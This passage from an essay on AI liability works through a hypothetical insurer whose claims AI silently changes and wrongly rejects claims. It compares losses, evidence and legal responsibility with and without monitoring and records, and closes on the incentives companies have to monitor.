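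In one version of events, the insurer keeps only verdicts and letters and has no monitoring. It notices the problem at the end of June, after 17 weeks of growing complaints. In the other version, it keeps full records and runs a daily check on a fixed set of old claims. The check raises an alarm on 2 March, and within a week all proposed rejections go to claims handlers.

| | Without monitoring and records | With them |
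|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong rejections | 340 | 20 |
| Cost at €2,000 each | €680,000 | €40,000 |
| Evidence about the change | A rise in complaints | The date, both version names and replays |
| Likely payment from the supplier | Nothing | €40,000 |
| Loss left with the insurer | €680,000 | Nothing |

If the insurer has no records, the supplier can suggest that the insurer edited its own instructions or that the spring storms brought harder claims. The supplier's logs from March may be gone. Even if the supplier admitted everything, the insurer would still bear a loss of €620,000 because of the cap. Records would let the insurer show that the change caused about 20 of the 22 wrong rejections that week, since it normally expects two. Early detection also keeps the loss below the cap.

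The insurer owes the customer the €4,000 in both versions. The dispute is about the €6,000, because English law generally requires insurers to pay within a reasonable time and lets customers claim for losses caused by an unjustified delay. If the insurer has kept no record of what the customer sent, it will struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds to reject the claim, and a court may resolve the doubt in the customer's favour. In the monitored version, the insurer can find the claim within days and pay it before the April rain.

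Records can also protect the claims handler who approved the rejection, for example by showing that the handler had only 90 seconds for each claim. Without them, the handler's name on the letter may be the only evidence of who did what, and a manager could easily blame the handler. But they could also show that the handler had the right document and enough time but didn't read it. Even then, the insurer would normally be liable to the customer for an employee's carelessness at work.

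### Does monitoring have to come before liability?

Some people argue that nobody can fairly be held liable for an AI system until someone monitors it, because without monitoring nobody can tell who caused what. The example supports part of this argument, since monitoring prevented 320 wrong rejections and the records made the clause about unannounced changes enforceable.

But many legal duties don't depend on monitoring. The insurer owes the €4,000 because of the policy, the hospital is liable for its diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step, and the maker of a defective alarm is liable under the Directive whether or not it was careless. In these cases the victim can be compensated while the companies are still arguing about the cause. Making victims wait for good monitoring would also reward the companies that monitor least.

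Monitoring can count against the organisation that does it. Suppose the alarm goes off on 2 March and the head of claims reads it, but nobody acts until the end of June. The supplier can use the insurer's own records to argue that only the first week's €40,000 was its fault, and that the insurer could have avoided the other €640,000. According to the UKJT, a victim's failure to intervene when errors first emerge is one example of fault that can reduce their damages, and contract law has a similar rule against recovering avoidable losses. Customers could also use the alarm to show that the insurer knew about the problem.

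Fixing problems may carry a legal risk too. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters suggest that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. This seems to punish responsible behaviour, but A&O Shearman argues that a developer that withholds updates is more likely to cause harm, and may breach its duty if it turns out to have one. Ignorance is also a weak defence in negligence, because courts consider what the defendant *should* have known.

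A company can still save money by not monitoring when few victims complain. Monitoring reduces the insurer's wrong rejections from 340 to 20. Suppose the insurer must compensate all 20 customers because its records prove the errors, but without monitoring it compensates only those who complain and win. Not monitoring then saves it money if fewer than about 6% of the 340 succeed (20 divided by 340), even before counting the cost of monitoring. That could easily happen, since most customers never complain. Liability alone therefore gives companies too little reason to monitor for small, widespread harms, which is a good argument for legal duties to monitor like those in the AI Act.

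An organisation that monitors its AI system can limit the legal risk by recording what it did about each alarm. If the head of claims had written on 2 March that the changed verdicts were all needless referrals and that an engineer would check again in two days, the delay might have been reasonable, but four months without a note after an alarm is much harder to defend.
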